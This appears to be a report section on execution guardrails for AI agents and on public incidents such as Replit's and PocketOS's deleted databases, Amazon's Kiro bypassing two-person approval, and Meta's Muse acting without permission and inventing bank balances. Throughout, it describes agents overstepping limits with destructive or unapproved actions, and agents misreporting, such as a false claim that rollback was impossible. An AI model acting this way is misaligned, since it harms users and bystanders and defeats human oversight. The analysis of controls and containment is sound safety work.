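A company can also enforce a procedure outside the model. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a gate for processes such as a money transfer, in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, validate the account and get approval before it moves any money. Before each tool call, the gate checks three things:

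1. The agent has completed every step that this call requires.
2. The call belongs at this point in the process.
3. The agent hasn't exceeded the limit on repeated calls.

If the agent tries to make the transfer before the approval step, the gate blocks the call and reports which step is missing. A team can write the required steps and limits in a configuration file without changing the gate's code.

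American Express describes a design but doesn't report error rates, false blocks or the effect on task success, and it doesn't say whether any of its own systems use the gate. The controlled tests of enforced order are therefore better evidence that such a gate would help. The gate also checks only whether a step is complete, not whether the agent did it correctly. If the agent validates the wrong account and then gets approval for the transfer, the gate will still allow the money to go to that account.

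## Incidents in which agents caused harm

American Express's gate is designed to block a transfer if the agent skipped the approval. In several public incidents, the rule the agent broke existed only as text, or the agent reached a live system by a route that no check covered. The damage depended mostly on what the agent could reach and whether anyone could restore what it had changed.

### Replit's deleted database

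In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs the user's code. He had spent nine days using the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a magazine article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told the agent to freeze the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had also forbidden code changes without his permission. The agent deleted the database despite these instructions.

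The agent was doing development work, but it could also write to the live production database. Either the model ignored the freeze instruction or the harness had dropped it from a long conversation. The agent later admitted breaking the freeze, but that doesn't show whether the instruction was in its context at the time. Either way, no guardrail outside the model enforced the freeze.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Such a false report can increase the damage, because a user who believes it may stop looking for a backup. Replit could avoid that risk by using its own records to show users which backups exist.

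Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved rollback, and added a planning-only mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. The separation is the strongest of these changes because it works even if the model ignores an instruction.

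### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran in the programming tool Cursor. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system.

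1. The agent found that a login credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file.
4. It sent a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give instructions. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

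The agent had instructions never to guess, and never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. Git is a system for tracking changes to code, so the second rule didn't literally cover deleting a storage volume. The process specification had a gap, but the model also broke the first rule by assuming, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test system.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. He writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that users could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. He doesn't mention a token that could change domains but not delete volumes.

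Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The company's chief executive replied to Crane that such a deletion shouldn't be possible and that Railway had tests for it. But most of the safeguards were in the dashboard and Railway's own agent tools, and this agent had called an older API directly.

The ordinary backups were deleted with the volume, so Crane first had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that couldn't see their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from a separate snapshot kept for disasters, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to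 the backups.

### Amazon's skipped sign-off

An agent can harm people who have never used it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a bug in 2025 and took one of the company's cloud services in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, and it bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to production systems.

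Amazon's process specification was right, but the guardrail didn't enforce it for this agent. If a company lets trusted engineers skip a check in an emergency, an agent that uses an engineer's account may be able to skip it too. An agent with its own, more limited account would not have that exemption. The customers who lost the service had no part in the agent's work, so they couldn't have stopped it.

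### Purchases and meetings without approval

In 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as an example of an agent that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in use. Operator had enough access to complete an order, and the step that should have stopped the purchase failed.

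If the model decides when to ask for confirmation, the requirement to ask is only another instruction it may fail to follow. A payment system can instead require the user to enter a code sent to her phone before it accepts each order. The agent can't skip that step as long as it can't read the phone's messages. Even then, the user may enter the code without reading the order because of approval fatigue.

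Meta added a stronger check to Muse, a personal agent that it launched in September 2026. A separate agent monitors Muse's planned actions and in certain cases has it ask for permission, according to Reuters reporter Katie Paul. Within days, a user named Matt Robb complained that Muse had gone too far in selling something for him on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) relays his account that Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, and that he learned of the visit only after the buyer had come to his building and waited.

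A Meta executive said the company was investigating, and that in similar earlier reports Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood points out that this doesn't show what happened in Robb's case. If Robb approved the pickup without noticing, the permission request was unclear or he didn't read it. If Muse never asked, the monitoring agent missed an action it should have held back. Only a record of the requests and his answers could show which happened.

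Robb then told Muse not to agree to pickups without checking with him. That may help, but it relies on the same model to follow the instruction. In November, Meta's staff also reported an unauthorised booking, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Accessed Private Apps* (2026).

### Muse's invented bank balances

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes a Meta employee who used Muse for weather and tide information for fishing. One message also included balances of $2,722.58 at one bank and $5,899.57 at another. He had never shared a bank account with Muse, and he feared that it was sending him another person's data.

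The bank balances in the Muse agent's messages were hallucinations. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's AI team blamed built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions, and said that the resulting inventions tended to involve uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. The prompts in the model's context therefore led it to generate a message when it had nothing to report, and it made up the content. No guardrail compared the message with the evidence. A simple check could have blocked it, because no tool had returned a bank balance.

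Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, while Meta says that users must opt in. Both Muse messages looked like privacy violations to the two employees, but the first contained invented information and needed a check on output, while the second seems to have come from real access and needed tighter permissions.

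Meta says that its staff use different versions of Muse than the public does, and that it tests the product on employees to get feedback for its privacy safeguards.

### Who pays for a false statement

An agent can cause a financial loss just by giving a wrong answer. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised Jake Moffatt a bereavement discount. When he claimed it, the airline refused and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

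In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission". The decision doesn't settle the law outside the province, but it shows why an airline needs to check its agent's replies as well as its tool calls.

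Rabanser and colleagues also mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Business owners bear the risk first, because a chatbot's answer doesn't change the law.

Users can also bear the consequences of an agent's actions. In a Railway support thread titled *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a user says that he asked an agent to set up a second program alongside his live application. The agent connected the new program to the live database, and this overwrote his data. His cheaper plan didn't include backups. Railway treated the agent's mistake as the user's own, replying that it doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions".

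### How much a case report can prove

The PocketOS case proves that such a failure is possible and shows how an agent working on a test system can find a key to the live one, which an average success rate would hide. But the case can't be used to estimate how often agents delete databases, because the report would be the same whether this happened once in ten thousand sessions or once in ten million.

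*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and security demonstrations. In 92 of them, an agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures (95%) caused real harm. People rarely publish harmless failures, so even a large collection of public records can't show what share of all such failures cause harm.

Among the registry's records in which a generative system acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents included real harm, compared with 8% of those involving agents that needed approval. Kumar and colleagues don't treat this difference as an effect of autonomy, because the records for agents that needed approval include only one accidental failure and one attack in the wild. Most of the others are demonstrations by researchers or reports of security flaws, which seldom harm anyone.

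Such a registry also cannot measure how well guardrails work, because an action that a gate blocks usually produces no incident, and reports rarely describe the controls well enough to compare them. The incidents are more useful for finding gaps in tests. For example, InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases, covers only failures triggered by an attacker, so it misses failures like those at Replit and PocketOS, where nobody attacked the agents.

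Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents and found 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. All 12 occurred both when a person was involved at every step and when the agent led the work. Requiring a person's involvement therefore doesn't rule out any of these failures, though the study can't show whether it makes them rarer. The collection is also incomplete, since 23 of 280 randomly sampled records that the search had not selected should have been included.

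Even the facts of a single case can be uncertain. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering his data, while the reposted magazine article credits Replit. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an automated incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss. In the PocketOS case, both main accounts come from companies with a reason to blame someone else.

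An agent's own explanation is weak evidence as well. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken. Both agents wrote these explanations afterwards, in reply to an angry user's question. Records made at the time would be better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends examining the agent's tool use, its written reasoning and the surrounding code. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because its harness didn't show it all the error messages.

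### Measures that limit the damage

When a gate or check misses a harmful action, containment can still make the harm less severe. The table applies six containment measures to these cases. Its entries are inferences from how each failure happened, since nobody has rerun the incidents with the measures in place.

| Measure | Would have contained | Would not have contained |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | PocketOS, Kiro | Muse's invented balances |
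| Separate test and live systems | Replit | Operator's purchase |
| Spending cap | A large purchase by Operator | Replit, PocketOS |
| Staged release | Kiro, if Amazon could apply the fix to part of the service first | PocketOS |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Replit, PocketOS | The disclosure of Robb's address |
| Undo | PocketOS | The disclosure of Robb's address |

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For PocketOS, a token that worked only in the test environment would have protected the live database. The rule has to cover every credential the agent can find, because the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task. Least privilege helps less when the task itself needs dangerous access. For example, an airline agent that must cancel bookings can still cancel the wrong one.

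**Separating test systems from live ones** lets an agent make mistakes on data that nobody depends on. Replit did this after the deletion. PocketOS already had a separate test environment, but the separation failed because one token gave access to both the test and live environments. Each environment therefore needs its own credentials. Separation can't help with tasks that have to happen in the real world, such as buying something.

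**Spending caps** limit how much an agent can lose without approval, but they let small unwanted purchases through. A cap should therefore cover total spending over a period as well as each purchase. With a limit of only $50 per purchase, an agent stuck in a loop could make 20 purchases of $40 and spend $800. A limit of $50 per day would stop it after the first purchase. A cap on money doesn't limit deletions, so an operator would need a separate cap, such as one on how many records the agent can delete in an hour.

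**Staged release** exposes a few users or a small part of a system to a change before the rest. It would have reduced the number of Amazon customers affected by Kiro's fix, if the faulty change could be confined to one part of the service. It works only if the operator waits for the results before extending the change. Meta's staff were still reporting mixed experiences with Muse in the week Paul described its launch, and the app had more than 10 million downloads by November. Staged release also does little for a company like PocketOS, which has only one live database and can lose it in the first failure.

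**Backups** have to be outside the agent's reach. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume also removed access to its ordinary backups, but Railway's separate snapshot survived. Backups also have to be recent. A nightly copy limits the loss to about a day's bookings, but the copy that Crane first restored was missing three months of them. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes how an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality show in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, and the show could no longer air. A complete copy on a system that the agent couldn't reach would have preserved the season.

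**Undo** is faster than restoring a backup, but it covers only the actions for which someone has built it. Railway delays the deletion of a whole volume by 48 hours. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a user had deleted tables inside a database and asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. Railway answered that the situations were very different because its safeguard doesn't cover commands run inside the database. Undo with a time limit also works only if someone notices the mistake in time, which is unlikely after a silent failure.

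Some harms can't be undone. In March 2026, an agent at Meta gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, which exposed sensitive company and user data to employees for about two hours, according to OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Meta could close the access, but that couldn't undo anything employees had already read. Similarly, an airline can reverse a wrong seat change but can't take back an email that sends one passenger's passport details to another, so it needs a gate or a person's approval before the email goes out.
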